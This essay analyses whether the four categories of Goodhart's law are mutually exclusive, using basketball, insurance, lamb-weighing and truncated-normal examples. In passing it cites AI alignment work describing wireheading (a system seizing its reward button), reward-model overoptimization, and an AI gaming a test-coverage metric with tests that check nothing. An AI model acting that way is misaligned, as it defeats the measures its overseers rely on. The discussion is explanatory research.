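# Whether the Four Categories of Goodhart's Law Are Mutually Exclusive

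## The four categories and what it means for them to exclude one another

Goodhart's law is the adage that once people start using a measure to guide their decisions, it becomes a worse indicator of what it was meant to measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom that even a statistical pattern that has looked steady tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised a shorter version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For instance, a school that pays its teachers by exam results may get better results without educating its pupils any better.

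That can happen in more than one way. The exam may have been a rough measure of learning from the start, so that a few of the top marks went to lucky pupils, or a teacher may secretly correct the answer sheets. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) proposed that the law covers several distinct mechanisms and named four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defined the four more formally, and later research on artificial intelligence has adopted these definitions.

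A list of four named categories suggests that each failure belongs in exactly one. Whether this is true matters in practice because *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a different remedy for each category. A measure that correlates more tightly with the goal reduces the regressional effect. For the extremal effect, the paper recommends settling for a high score rather than the highest possible; for the causal effect, checking that the measure causes the outcome before trying to change it; and for the adversarial effect, keeping the measure secret from the people being measured. These remedies are not interchangeable. Making an exam less noisy, for example, will not stop a teacher from changing students' answers.

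### Goal, proxy and regulator

Manheim and Garrabrant start from a system that can be in different states. The goal, G, assigns each state a number for how good the regulator considers it. "Regulator" is their term for whoever makes the choice, which need not be a government body. The regulator cannot observe G directly and so acts on a proxy, M, which also assigns each state a number. Other writers use V for the goal and U for the proxy. The difference M − G is the proxy error, ε. In the simplest version, the regulator sets a threshold c and permits only states where M is at least c. A higher threshold means harder optimization.

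Setting a threshold is a form of selection, in which the regulator chooses among cases that already exist, or that it could sample, without changing them. In an intervention, the regulator acts on the system to give some variable a value, which statisticians write as do(M = m) when the variable is the proxy. For example, a university selects when it admits the applicants with the highest marks, and intervenes if it then adds ten points to the marks of everyone it has admitted. The original marks came from knowledge and luck, and selection does not change this, but the extra ten points came from the registrar and carry no information about anybody's knowledge. An intervention can therefore disconnect a variable from its usual causes, which selection by itself never does.

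### The four definitions

One example can illustrate all four categories. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, so a team that wants good players (the goal) might recruit by height (the proxy). Parts of the example come from comments by a user called Unnamed on Garrabrant's original post. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) 2018 announcement of the joint paper, gives a version of the example for each category.

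In the **regressional** category, a regulator who selects for a proxy selects for both the true goal and "the difference between the proxy and the goal". Manheim and Garrabrant model this as M = G + ε, where M is the proxy, G is the goal, and ε is normally distributed random noise. A state with a large M probably has a large G, but it probably also has a large ε, so G will predictably fall short of M. In the basketball case, a random seven-footer (2.13 m) in his twenties would probably play quite well but below professional standard, while Unnamed pointed out that the league's most valuable player was only 6 feet 3 inches (1.91 m). Height helps, but it is one factor among several, and a team that picks the tallest man gets someone unremarkable in the others. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects because it applies to every inexact measure.

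In **extremal** Goodhart, the proxy takes an extreme value, where conditions "may be very different from the ordinary worlds" in which people saw the proxy and goal go together (the reference distribution). Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, reached 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m) because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet, so he was far worse at basketball than the usual relationship between height and skill would predict. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The usual relationship holds fairly well for the heights people have studied but predicts skill poorly beyond them.

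In the causal category, "an action on the part of the regulator causes the collapse". The proxy and the goal are correlated, but not because the proxy causes the goal, and the regulator changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. The basketball example for this category swaps the usual roles, making skill the proxy and height the goal. A person who wants to be taller notices that tall people are good at basketball and starts practising. Height and practice both contribute to skill, but practice doesn't make anyone taller. The same problem arises when height is the proxy for skill and a coach measures his players in thick-soled shoes. Demski and Garrabrant's own example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain.

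In the **adversarial** category, "an agent with different goals than the regulator causes the collapse". Suppose an agent has a goal W which competes with G for the same resources. If the agent knows that the regulator rewards large M, it has a reason to make large values of M coincide with large values of W, and large values of M then stop coinciding with large values of G. An aspiring professional might lie about his height. Unnamed gives the example of a college player who grows his hair up so that the scouts measure to the top of it. *Goodhart Taxonomy* treats this category as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original remark about monetary control.

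### Three ways for exclusivity to fail

Co-occurrence is when two distinct mechanisms operate in the same case. Suppose an insurer keeps one file for fire damage and another for water damage. On the same night, a wiring fault starts a fire in a kitchen and a pipe bursts in the bathroom on the other side of the house. The claim goes into both files, but the two kinds of damage are still easy to tell apart. The burnt cupboards belong in the fire file and the ruined bathroom floor in the water file, and the cupboards would have burnt even if the pipe had not burst.

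Suppose instead that the pipe holds, but the fire brigade's hoses ruin the hall carpet. If the insurer defines fire damage as whatever would not have happened without the fire, and water damage as whatever water did, the carpet fits both definitions. This is overlap, and examining the single mechanism more closely will not settle which file the damage belongs in. Adding a file for river floods would create a case of inclusion, because all river flood damage is water damage, but water damage can also come from a burst pipe.

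Let A be the set of mechanisms that satisfy one definition and B the set that satisfy another. The definitions exclude each other when A and B have no members in common, and overlap when they have at least one. The second definition includes the first when every member of A is also in B. Co-occurrence requires only that a single case contain one mechanism from A and a different one from B, which can happen even when the definitions exclude each other.

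A rough test for whether two categories co-occur is to remove one mechanism and see whether the other still has an effect. Suppose a team recruits by the heights that players report, and some players add an inch or two. If every player were honest, the tallest recruits would still tend to be less skilled than their height suggests. If some players lied but true height predicted skill perfectly, the liars would still get in ahead of better players. The regressional and adversarial effects are therefore separate, although both occur in the same selection and harm the team.

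Manheim and Garrabrant expected real cases to mix the categories, writing that the four forms "often occur together, but defining them individually is useful". On their account, the regressional effect occurs whenever a regulator selects by an inexact measure, which includes nearly every real failure where selection has also reached an extreme region or met with gaming. Garrabrant's post and the joint paper both refer to "(at least) four" mechanisms, which leaves room for a fifth. Manheim and Garrabrant claimed neither that each case belongs to only one category nor that the four categories cover every case, so finding two of the effects in one real episode does not refute their taxonomy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits them with a separation of cases and adds that they did not fully formalise the problem.

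Demski and Garrabrant do claim that the four forms differ in mechanism. They write that the forms "work in very different ways" and tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization, in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If two forms overlapped, or one included another, that would count against the claim that their mechanisms differ, and the literature contains a possible example of each.

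*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) offers a possible case of one category containing another. It studies reward models, which are learned scoring systems that stand in for a better judge of a language model's answers, and suggests thinking of the causal effect as "a generalization of regressional Goodhart". Suppose that long answers tend to be good only because informative answers are both long and good. A reward model may learn to score length, and selecting for its score then yields longer answers that are no better. If that is a causal effect, and regressional effects are a special case of it, then the regressional category is part of the causal one. But when the regulator in much the same situation overlooks a common cause and merely selects, Manheim and Garrabrant count the result as regressional or extremal, and expressly not as causal. One category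 therefore contains the other only if "causal" covers selection, which it does not under their definition.

Wireheading, in which a system that learns from a reward button seizes control of the button, is a candidate for overlap that is harder to dismiss, because Garrabrant himself helped to put it forward. Demski and Garrabrant describe it in two ways. In the first, ordinary actions leave the button alone, while the highest-scoring actions belong to a cluster of outliers that tamper with it, which sounds extremal. In the second, the system intervenes and so breaks an observed correlation between the reward process and the behaviour people wanted, which sounds causal. They do not choose between the two, and they allow that wireheading may be a fifth type or "something all its own". Both descriptions refer to the same act of tampering, and removing it removes everything that either one describes,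 so the removal test gives no sign of two mechanisms operating together.

### What each definition divides by

The trouble with the carpet began with the insurer's definitions, which classified fire damage by its origin and water damage by the substance that caused it. The four categories mix their criteria in a similar way.

| Category | The fact that decides membership | In the basketball case |
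|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy contains error, and selection picks up the error along with the goal | A typical seven-footer plays below the standard his height suggests |
| Extremal | Optimization has reached a region unlike the reference distribution | The tallest man on record needs leg braces |
| Causal | The regulator's own act changed the relation between proxy and goal | Practising basketball in order to grow |
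| Adversarial | Another party, with a goal of its own, changed the relation | A player lies about his height |

In *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, the LessWrong user grue_slinky tentatively objected that the categories are not all defined in the same terms. The regressional and extremal categories, and perhaps the causal one, have statistical definitions, while the adversarial category is defined in terms of agents. This makes it very hard to show that the categories are mutually exclusive or that they cover everything. The user later more or less accepted the mixed classification, reasoning that the phenomenon has too many sides for any single formalism and that a mixed classification may be the best anyone can realistically do.

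"Red" and "green" exclude each other because they are two values of one variable, so nobody has to check each red thing to make sure it isn't green all over. "Red" and "square" are values of different variables, so a thing can be both. Definitions that refer to different facts are likewise compatible unless someone adds a clause to keep them apart. The regressional category is defined by noise in the proxy, and the extremal category by the search having reached an unfamiliar region. A regulator can be in an unfamiliar region with a noisy proxy, and the two definitions as they stand don't determine how much of the resulting loss belongs to each category.

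Manheim and Garrabrant supply something like the missing rule of exclusion at two of the borders between categories. They state that regressional and extremal effects need selection pressure and involve no intervention by the regulator, while causal effects arise from an intervention. So when an act is clearly either selection or intervention, the causal category excludes the regressional and the extremal. The other border, between the causal and adversarial categories, depends on who acted. A teacher who alters grades produces a causal effect if the teacher is the regulator, but they add in a footnote that a teacher who is an agent makes for "a different case". The same alteration therefore changes category with the teacher's role.

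That second border soon fails, because Manheim and Garrabrant write that in the adversarial category other agents produce their effects "following any of the earlier paradigms". An agent can add noise, push the system into an extreme region or interfere with its causes. The adversarial category describes who causes an effect, while the other three describe how it happens, so a single effect may well belong to the adversarial category and one of the others. The paper also describes one of its adversarial subtypes as a form of causal effect.

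The word "agent" also raises the question of motive, which is not always clear. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy*, a post on applying the scheme to everyday matters, says it cannot classify the effects of power. People deceive the powerful to get something from them, which is plainly adversarial. But people also give way in arguments to someone who has gained power, without any hostility or plan, and that person then learns less from winning. Winning has become a worse proxy because of the behaviour of people with their own goals. Whether this is adversarial depends on whether the definition requires them to manipulate the measure on purpose. Manheim and Garrabrant's short definition does not settle this, because it mentions only an agent with different goals.

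### Two meanings of "Goodhart effect"

The paper also gives two accounts of what has to go wrong for a Goodhart effect to occur. It opens with failures in which a regulator has used a measure so heavily that more optimization is "ineffective or harmful", which concerns how much of the goal the regulator achieves. A few lines later, it says a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization "causes a collapse of the statistical relationship" between goal and proxy. A shortfall in the goal and a collapse of this relationship often occur together, but either can occur alone.

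A small calculation with the regressional model shows a weakened relation alongside a better outcome. Let G and ε be independent, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1, and let M = G + ε. Since goal and error contribute equally to the spread of M, on average half of any high score is error. The goal curve, meaning the average goal value at each proxy value, is therefore a straight line:

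E[G | M = m] = m/2

Across the whole population, the correlation between M and G is about 0.71. If the regulator keeps only the top 1 per cent by M, the correlation within that group is only about 0.30, with M averaging about 3.8 and G about 1.9.

The correlation has fallen by more than half, mainly because the survivors differ so little in M that error accounts for most of the remaining variation. The regulator has still done well, since the average goal value has risen from 0 to 1.9 and a stricter threshold would raise it further. The goal curve has not moved, because one more unit of M still brings half a unit of G. There has therefore been a fair amount of "collapse" if the word refers to the correlation coefficient, but none if it refers to the goal curve. Similarly, 1.9 is a shortfall compared with the 3.8 expected from the proxy, but not compared with the regulator's starting point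 of 0. grue_slinky, who had the usual statements of the law in mind, concluded that the regressional category describes nothing the law was about and could be dropped.

Wadlow gives the opposite combination, in which the correlation across the population is intact but the team does about as badly as it could. If he joins a group of ten thousand men of ordinary height, among whom ability rises with height, he barely alters the correlation. But a team that recruits the tallest person from the group gets someone who cannot run. *Goodhart Taxonomy* makes the general point that very large proxy values are rare, so they can coincide with small goal values "without breaking the statistical correlation".

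Later mathematical work separates the two meanings further by grading the damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law from a strong one, in which proxy and goal correlate negatively among the top values of the proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains what each grade means for the regulator. In the benign grade, optimizing the proxy continues to help. If the correlation among the top scorers shrinks towards zero, further optimization becomes useless. If it turns negative and the expected goal value declines as the threshold rises, further optimization does harm.

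These grades do not correspond to the four categories. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* models the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy, the same equation that Manheim and Garrabrant use for the regressional effect. The law is very weak when the discrepancy is normally distributed, but it takes the strong form when very large errors are common enough relative to very large goal values. Readers who agree on all the numbers can still classify the strong form differently. It is regressional if sorted by mechanism, because selection has only picked up error. But *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes the regressional effect as by far the most benign and says the option with the largest proxy value remains the best choice, so a reader who relies on that description would put the strong form in another category.

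Some recent usage departs entirely from the original definition. *The Compliance Gap* (2026), on AI systems that promise to follow instructions about how to do a task and then do not, cites Manheim and Garrabrant for a regressional effect in which the correlation "breaks at the optimum". Manheim and Garrabrant's model has no such breaking point. The goal curve is a straight line that rises for as long as the proxy does.

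## Where regressional effects end and extremal effects begin

*Goodhart Taxonomy* uses that straight line to separate the two effects. Garrabrant writes that in a plain normal distribution, the extremal effect disappears and the regressional effect remains. As the proxy increases, the shortfall keeps growing, but so does the goal, so the regulator never does better by choosing a lower proxy value.

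### A normal distribution inside a circle

To show an extremal effect, Garrabrant takes a normal distribution and cuts off its edge. Let the proxy M and the goal G each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8. At any proxy value m, the goal values then have mean 0.8m and standard deviation 0.6. Now suppose that only points inside a circle around the origin are possible. Garrabrant doesn't specify the numbers, but a radius of 5 is convenient, so that M² + G² < 25. This circle removes only about one point in 5,000, and the correlation is still 0.80 to two decimal places.

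At each proxy value m, the circle limits the goal to √(25 − m²). When m is 3, the limit is 4, far above the typical goal value of 2.4, so it has little effect. When m is 4, the limit is 3, which is lower than the average goal value would have been without the circle. When m is 5, at the edge of the circle, the goal can only be 0.

| Proxy value m | Highest possible goal | Average goal without the circle | Average goal with the circle |
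|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 3.65 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 4.5 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 4.9 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The last column comes from the standard formula for the mean of a normal distribution with its upper tail missing:

E[G | M = m] = 0.8m − 0.6 × φ(b)/Φ(b), where b = (√(25 − m²) − 0.8m)/0.6

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below b. The lower edge of the circle matters only when m is almost exactly 5. The goal curve rises to about 2.7 at a proxy value of roughly 3.65 and then falls.

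A regulator who studied 1,000 cases would probably miss the fall in the goal value. The highest proxy value in the sample is typically near 3.2, and only about one point in 14,000 lies beyond the peak. Up to 3.2, the curve is almost indistinguishable from a straight line with slope 0.8, so the regulator would expect a goal value of 4 at the edge of the circle. Random sampling would need well over a hundred million draws, on average, to produce a single point with a proxy value above 4.5. Garrabrant describes the example in terms of such a search, where taking the best of more and more points improves both proxy and goal at first, but eventually the boundary determines which point has the highest proxy value.

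The regulator should take the largest proxy value available if the distribution has no circle, but stop near 3.65 if it does. The regulator can't tell which is the case from a thousand ordinary cases. *Embedded Agency* describes quantilization, a method that doesn't require knowing. The regulator starts from a trusted distribution of options whose average error is at most c, keeps the top fraction f by proxy value and picks one of those at random. The expected overestimate is then at most c/f, which is the highest the average error in the top fraction could be if all the error fell there. With an average error of 0.02 and the top 1 per cent, for example, the limit is 2. This limit holds whether the error is ordinary noise or comes from a boundary nobody has seen.

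### Whether the extremal effect is a special case

A reader of Garrabrant's post would have classed "the tails come apart" as extremal, and asked whether extremal was "just" a special case of regressional. The phrase means that the cases with the highest proxy values are usually not the ones with the highest goal values, even when the two correlate strongly. On a graph with the proxy on the horizontal axis and the goal on the vertical, the cases form a tilted ellipse whose rightmost point is not its topmost point.

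Garrabrant, who evidently wrote the reply, said that extremal is not a special case, but that "you cannot seperate them completely because regressional is always there". The tails also diverge in the uncut ellipse, so he left that under regressional. He added that with the boundary in place, optimization does more than miss the best point and is "actively working against you".

A proxy value of 4.9 illustrates his point. Without the circle, the average goal would be 3.9, which is 1.0 below the proxy. The circle lowers it by a further 3.0, to 0.9. The loss of 1.0 occurs with or without the circle, so two distinguishable mechanisms are reducing the goal in the same selection, which makes this a case of co-occurrence.

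The removal test gives a less clear result in the other direction. If the correlation were perfect, every point would lie on the line G = M, and the circle would stop both variables at about 3.5. The point with the highest proxy value would then also have the highest goal value, so the boundary would cause no loss. In this example, the extremal loss depends on the proxy being inexact. But one mechanism can depend on another without being an instance of it. For the extremal category to fall within the regressional one, every extremal mechanism would have to satisfy the regressional definition, and a proxy without noise provides a counterexample. Suppose that G = M up to M = 4, and that G = 8 − M above that. A regulator who pushes M to 5 gets a goal value of 3, below the maximum of 4, even though there is no random error for selection to pick up.

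This counterexample works only if "regressional" refers to noise, as it does in Manheim and Garrabrant's model. *Goodhart Taxonomy* says more broadly that the regressional effect appears whenever proxy and goal are not exactly the same, and in the noiseless example they differ by 2 when M is 5. On that wording, regressional effects are always there, but only because every failure of a proxy involves some difference between proxy and goal. Extremal effects would then be a special case of regressional ones, which Garrabrant denies. His two statements fit together better on the narrower reading, where "always there" is the empirical claim that practically every real measure contains some noise.

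### Whether a falling goal marks the border

The circle suggests calling an effect extremal when more optimization lowers the goal. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses the word this way, defining the extremal category by a threshold past which more optimization gives "actively worse" outcomes. For example, an AI system told to maximize test coverage, the share of a program's code that its automatic tests run, can write tests that run the code without checking its logic. In the paper's regressional category, the correlation between proxy and goal degrades under optimization. Fast code tends to be well engineered when programmers put in normal effort, but an agent that optimizes hard for speed produces fast code that nobody can maintain.

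These two definitions don't exclude each other. If a correlation keeps degrading, it may turn negative, and the same proxy then fits both definitions. The paper also places the speed example's failure at "high optimization intensity", which sounds much like Garrabrant's extremal category.

The rule's second problem is that ordinary noise can make the goal curve fall. *Embedded Agency* gives an example in its discussion of the regressional effect. The goal has a normal distribution with variance 1, and the proxy is the goal plus or minus 10, with even odds. Suppose a farmer wants to keep his heaviest lambs, and the true weights of all his lambs have a standard deviation of 1 kg. He weighed half of them on a scale that reads 10 kg too high and half on one that reads 10 kg too low, and nobody recorded which scale was used for which lamb.

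A lamb whose reading is 8 kg above average is almost certainly 2 kg lighter than average, since otherwise it would have to be 18 kg heavier, and by the same reasoning one whose reading is 8 kg below average is almost certainly 2 kg heavier. The expected weight therefore falls by 4 kg as the reading rises from 8 kg below average to 8 kg above. If the farmer keeps the half of the flock with the highest readings, he gets every lamb weighed on the scale that reads high, and these are on average no heavier than the rest. If he keeps only the tenth with the highest readings, they average about 1.4 kg above the flock, compared with 1.8 kg for the heaviest tenth.

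Demski and Garrabrant's remedy is a Bayes estimate, which uses the known distribution of goals and errors to calculate the expected goal value for each reading. In this example it removes nearly all the noise, and the farmer would correctly prefer the lamb that reads 8 kg low to the one that reads 8 kg high. In the ordinary normal case, the same method only lowers his expectations and leaves his ranking unchanged. If an extremal effect were defined as one where a correct estimate would change the choice, the definition would include the circle but also the scales, although neither scale behaves any differently at high readings. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* showed that heavy-tailed error, whose large values become rare only slowly, can also make the goal fall even where there is no boundary.

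Sorting by the direction of the goal is coherent, but it classifies outcomes. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* does this explicitly by following E[G | M > m], the average goal value among everything above the threshold. In the plain normal case, this average rises without limit and the correlation above the threshold remains positive, so the case meets the paper's conditions for no Goodhart effect. The circle example is harder to place, even under this scheme. Its average falls as the threshold rises, which is how the paper introduces the strong form, but it falls towards 0, while the paper's summary of the strong form has the goal going to its minimum, which is −5 here.

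### What the regulator has already seen

*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. This suggests the two could also be separated by whether the regulator has gone beyond the values already observed. The comparison also explains why extremal effects are harder to anticipate, since weak optimization may show no sign of trouble before the behaviour changes sharply.

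If extremal effects begin where the observed data end, the border moves with the amount of data. Suppose two regulators face the same distribution inside the same circle, and both choose a state with a proxy value of 4.5. The first has seen 1,000 cases, none above about 3.2, so it is extrapolating. The second has seen a billion, including a handful above 4.5 whose goal values average a little under 2, so it is interpolating, and the drop is already in its records. The circle reduces the goal by the same amount and through the same mechanism in both cases, yet this criterion would classify the loss as extremal for the first regulator and regressional for the second.

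Robert Wadlow, who was 8 feet 11 inches tall, is another example. A basketball scout who has only measured college players would have to extrapolate to predict how well Wadlow would play. A doctor who has treated many patients with pituitary gigantism has seen what extreme height does to the legs and would not need to extrapolate in the same way.

Extrapolation alone does not produce an extremal effect. In the plain normal distribution, a regulator who has seen no metric values above 3.2 can choose a state where the metric is 8 and still get what the straight line predicts. An extremal effect requires the relation between metric and goal to be different at those values, and the lack of data only explains why the regulator doesn't know whether it is.

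Garrabrant's post uses sugar as an example. Sweet food went with good nutrition when sugar was scarce, but stopped doing so once people could have as much as they wanted. In the comments, a reader objected that extrapolating beyond one's data is not really Goodhart's law, and preferred to reserve the term for cases such as artificial sweeteners, where sweetness stays within its usual range but no longer indicates calories. The reply added a further condition, that a mismatch with the original data counts only if the proxy is large and optimization made it so. This excludes, for instance, a regulator who moves to a new country and finds that an old measure doesn't work there. The condition doesn't distinguish regressional from extremal failures caused by optimization, because optimization pushes up the proxy in both.

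*A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a more personal version of the criterion: regressional effects occur "over the normal range of experience", and extremal effects become noticeable only outside it. In one example, a person judges how well others reason by how much they agree with him. Two economists may agree because they had the same training, so agreement is a noisy sign of good reasoning. If he sought as much agreement as possible, he would end up with an identical copy of himself. The post pairs other ordinary errors with absurd ones in the same way, and concedes that the two errors in each pair are of the same type, with a "whopping quantitative distinction" between them.

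The post defends the distinction as useful. It argues that warning someone against overrating people with a similar education helps, while warning them not to create a copy of themselves or become dictator of a small country would be useless to nearly everyone. This is a fair reason to keep two terms, but it makes the boundary depend on who receives the advice. An actual dictator hears agreement every day from people who dare not disagree (the post is also uncertain about which category power belongs in). There is also no obvious place to draw the line between a colleague with the same degree and an exact copy, since a sibling who went to the same university would fall somewhere in between. The post admits that the distinction rests on "subjective qualities" of human beings, not on a mathematical fact.

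### Early failure and late failure

A commenter on the same post argued that no signal can suffer from both effects, because the regressional effect makes a signal fail as soon as someone optimizes for it, while the extremal effect makes it fail only after optimizing has worked well for a while. The commenter's regressional example is an empty email inbox, which is normally a decent sign of having dealt with everything but would immediately become worthless with a filter that deletes all incoming mail. In the extremal example, more time spent exercising improves health up to a point, but not if a person has to take stimulants to exercise instead of sleeping.

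These definitions don't describe Garrabrant's categories, although the conclusion does follow from them. In the normal case, where the goal curve is straight, the proxy never stops working. The inbox filter is also a poor example of a regressional effect because it intervenes on the proxy, which would make it causal by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition. For a regressional version, the commenter could pick out the weeks from the past year that ended with the emptiest inbox. Most would be weeks when the work got done, and a few would be weeks when hardly anybody wrote.

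The argument also relies on two meanings of "fail". In the circle example, the proxy fails immediately if failing means that the goal falls short of the proxy, with a shortfall of 0.2 when m is 1 and 0.6 when m is 3, but it works until about 3.65 if failing means that more optimization does harm. The farmer's scales even reverse the commenter's order, since keeping the top half gains him nothing while keeping the top tenth gains him 1.4 kg. Demski and Garrabrant's claim about timing avoids this difficulty because it covers only the start of each effect and allows the regressional effect to continue after the extremal one has begun.

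### Model insufficiency and change in regime

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal category into two subtypes that say more about what goes wrong. In the first, **model insufficiency**, the true relation between proxy and goal is the same everywhere, but the regulator has learned a simplified version of it. The simplification is roughly accurate in the region where the data came from and gets worse as selection moves away. Their formula is

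M = G(s) + G′(s)

where s is the state and G′ is the part of the proxy that comes from the simplification. This looks much like the regressional model M = G + ε. The difference is that ε is random noise, whereas G′ depends on the state and so can be small in ordinary states and large in extreme ones. A typical case is fitting a straight line to a curve because the bend is too slight to notice in the available data.

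Another reader of Garrabrant's post illustrated this with invented ratings for basketball players. Players of 170, 180, 190 and 200 cm score 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 respectively. The reader observed that nearly any smooth relation looks straight over a short enough range, and that very tall people are so scarce that nobody knows whether ratings are still rising at 220 cm. The best straight line through the four ratings rises by 0.023 per centimetre. For Wadlow, at 272 cm, it predicts a rating of 3.1, about twice the 200 cm player's.

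The second subtype is a **change in regime**, where the relation itself differs between regions:

G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a

Even a regulator who has learned the first relation perfectly will make mistakes above the threshold a. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can tolerate, so measured speed no longer relates to damage in the same way. Another is the relation between wind speed and altitude, which changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

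The formula also confirms that a falling goal is an unreliable sign of an extremal effect. Suppose that a is 4, x is 0 and y is −1. The goal drops from 4 to 3 as the proxy M passes 4, but then rises one for one with M, reaching 5 when M is 6. A regulator who pushes the proxy far enough ends up better off than one who stops at 4, despite the change in regime.

Garrabrant's circle doesn't fit either subtype perfectly, but model insufficiency fits better than a change in regime. The circle applies everywhere and has more effect as m increases, so there is no value a at which the regime changes, even though Garrabrant writes that at some point the correlation "stopped mattering" and the boundary took over. The circle lowers the average goal by less than 0.01 at a proxy value of 3, by about 0.1 at 3.5 and by 0.6 at 4. One formula describes the whole curve, but a regulator with 1,000 cases would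 mistake it for a straight line, and Manheim and Garrabrant's model insufficiency includes cases where there were too few observations to reveal the true relation. With only those 1,000 cases, though, the regulator also couldn't tell this gradual bend from a sudden break at 3.5. Wadlow could also fit either subtype, because one could say that a straight line was always too simple a description of how height affects skill, or that the pituitary disorder put him under a different relation.

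Manheim and Garrabrant's treatment of omitted causes is harder to reconcile with a clean boundary between regressional and extremal effects. They consider a regulator who selects by a metric without realising that it depends on a factor X as well as on the goal. If X has the same distribution as the error the regulator had assumed, the result is a worse regressional effect. If X has a different distribution, the result is model insufficiency, which is an extremal effect. If X contains a nonlinearity, they call the result a change in regime.

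Suppose that X is the scale on which each lamb stood. A farmer who expects errors of exactly plus or minus 10 kg has assumed the right distribution, so his problem is regressional. His neighbour weighs the same lambs on the same two faulty scales but expects the errors to follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 kg. He would guess that a lamb reading 8 kg above average is very slightly heavier than average, when it is really about 2 kg lighter than average. By Manheim and Garrabrant's rule his problem is model insufficiency, even though such a reading is not unusual in this flock. If both farmers keep the lambs with the highest readings, they will keep the same ones, yet the rule classifies the same mechanism as regressional for one farmer and extremal for the other.

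## Whether regressional and extremal effects are one statistical phenomenon

If a farmer's expectations about his scales can move a loss from one category to the other, perhaps there was only ever one effect. The argument for this view has three premises:

1. Both effects concern how much of the goal a regulator gets at a given proxy value, so both show up in the goal curve, E[G | M = m]. A regressional effect is a gap between the curve and the proxy, and an extremal effect is a place where the curve departs from its earlier course.
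2. The joint distribution of the goal G and the error ε determines the whole curve.
3. "Regressional" and "extremal" are therefore names for two stretches of a single curve.

On this view, asking which mechanism caused a loss is like asking whether a hill and its steep part are two hills.

The second premise is true, but only because ε is defined as M − G, which lets anyone rewrite a list of proxy and goal values as a list of goals and errors. This works as well for a boundary like Garrabrant's circle as for random noise. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023), a mathematical post on when selection by a flawed measure fails, acknowledges that the error may be an artificial construction and that pairs of proxy and goal values may describe the world better. The unity argument needs more than a common notation. Thomas and Kwa make it much stronger by showing that a change in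 the noise alone can turn a curve that keeps rising into one that collapses.

### How the shape of the error decides the outcome

Thomas and Kwa assume that the error is independent of the goal, which means that knowing how good a case is tells the regulator nothing about how wrong its proxy value is likely to be. The regulator keeps every case with a proxy value of at least t. They ask what happens to the average goal value of these cases as t rises. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give exact conditions for two opposite outcomes:

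- **The average goal grows without limit** if G has a finite mean and no upper bound, and P(ε > t + 1)/P(ε > t) falls to 0 as t rises. Normally distributed error meets this condition.
- **The average goal returns to E[G], its value before any selection,** if G has a finite mean, ε is subexponential, and large goal values are sufficiently rarer than large errors. Formally, tᵖ × P(G > t)/P(ε > t) must fall to 0 for some p greater than 1.

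"Subexponential" is a slightly stricter version of "heavy-tailed". It means that when the sum of two independent errors is huge, one of them almost always makes up nearly all of it.

The first outcome depends on how quickly normal errors become rare. An error more than 11 standard deviations above the mean is about 40,000 times rarer than one more than 10 above. For any goal value c, a case with a goal below c needs an error of more than t − c to reach the threshold t, while a case with a goal above c + 1 can reach it with an error one unit smaller. As t rises, that one unit makes a larger and larger difference, and cases with goals below c become a negligible share of those that pass. Because this holds for every c, the average goal among passing cases grows without limit.

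If the error has a heavy tail, needing one unit less of it hardly improves a case's chance of passing. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ and the threshold is 1,000. A case with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 1,000, and a case with a goal value of 5 needs an error of at least 995, which is only about 1.5 per cent more likely. A good case has almost no advantage over an average one, so the cases that pass are a nearly random sample with enormous errors.

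A case could also pass because its goal value is close to t. Even a few such cases could keep the average goal value up, since each contributes about t, so large goal values have to be rarer than large errors by a factor that grows faster than t. If the goal has the heavier tail by the same margin, the average error returns to its starting value instead, and selection acts almost entirely on the goal.

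Thomas and Kwa call the second outcome "catastrophic", meaning only that the regulator ends up no better off than with no selection. The average value of the goal rises at first, then falls as more of the selection pressure goes into finding large errors.

Changing a single number can switch one outcome to the other. Let the goal be standard normal, and let the chance of an error above x shrink like e to the power −xᶜ. As selection tightens, the average goal grows without limit if c is greater than 1, levels off at 1 if c is exactly 1, and returns to 0 if c is less than 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar levelling-off in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 with exponentially distributed error. In all these cases, selection picks up independent noise along with the goal, and no boundary or faulty formula is responsible.

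This strongly supports the unity argument, at least for outcomes. Thomas and Kwa describe their subject as the regressional case. Yet when the error is heavy-tailed, following Garrabrant's advice for that case and choosing the option with the largest proxy value can eliminate all the gains from selection.

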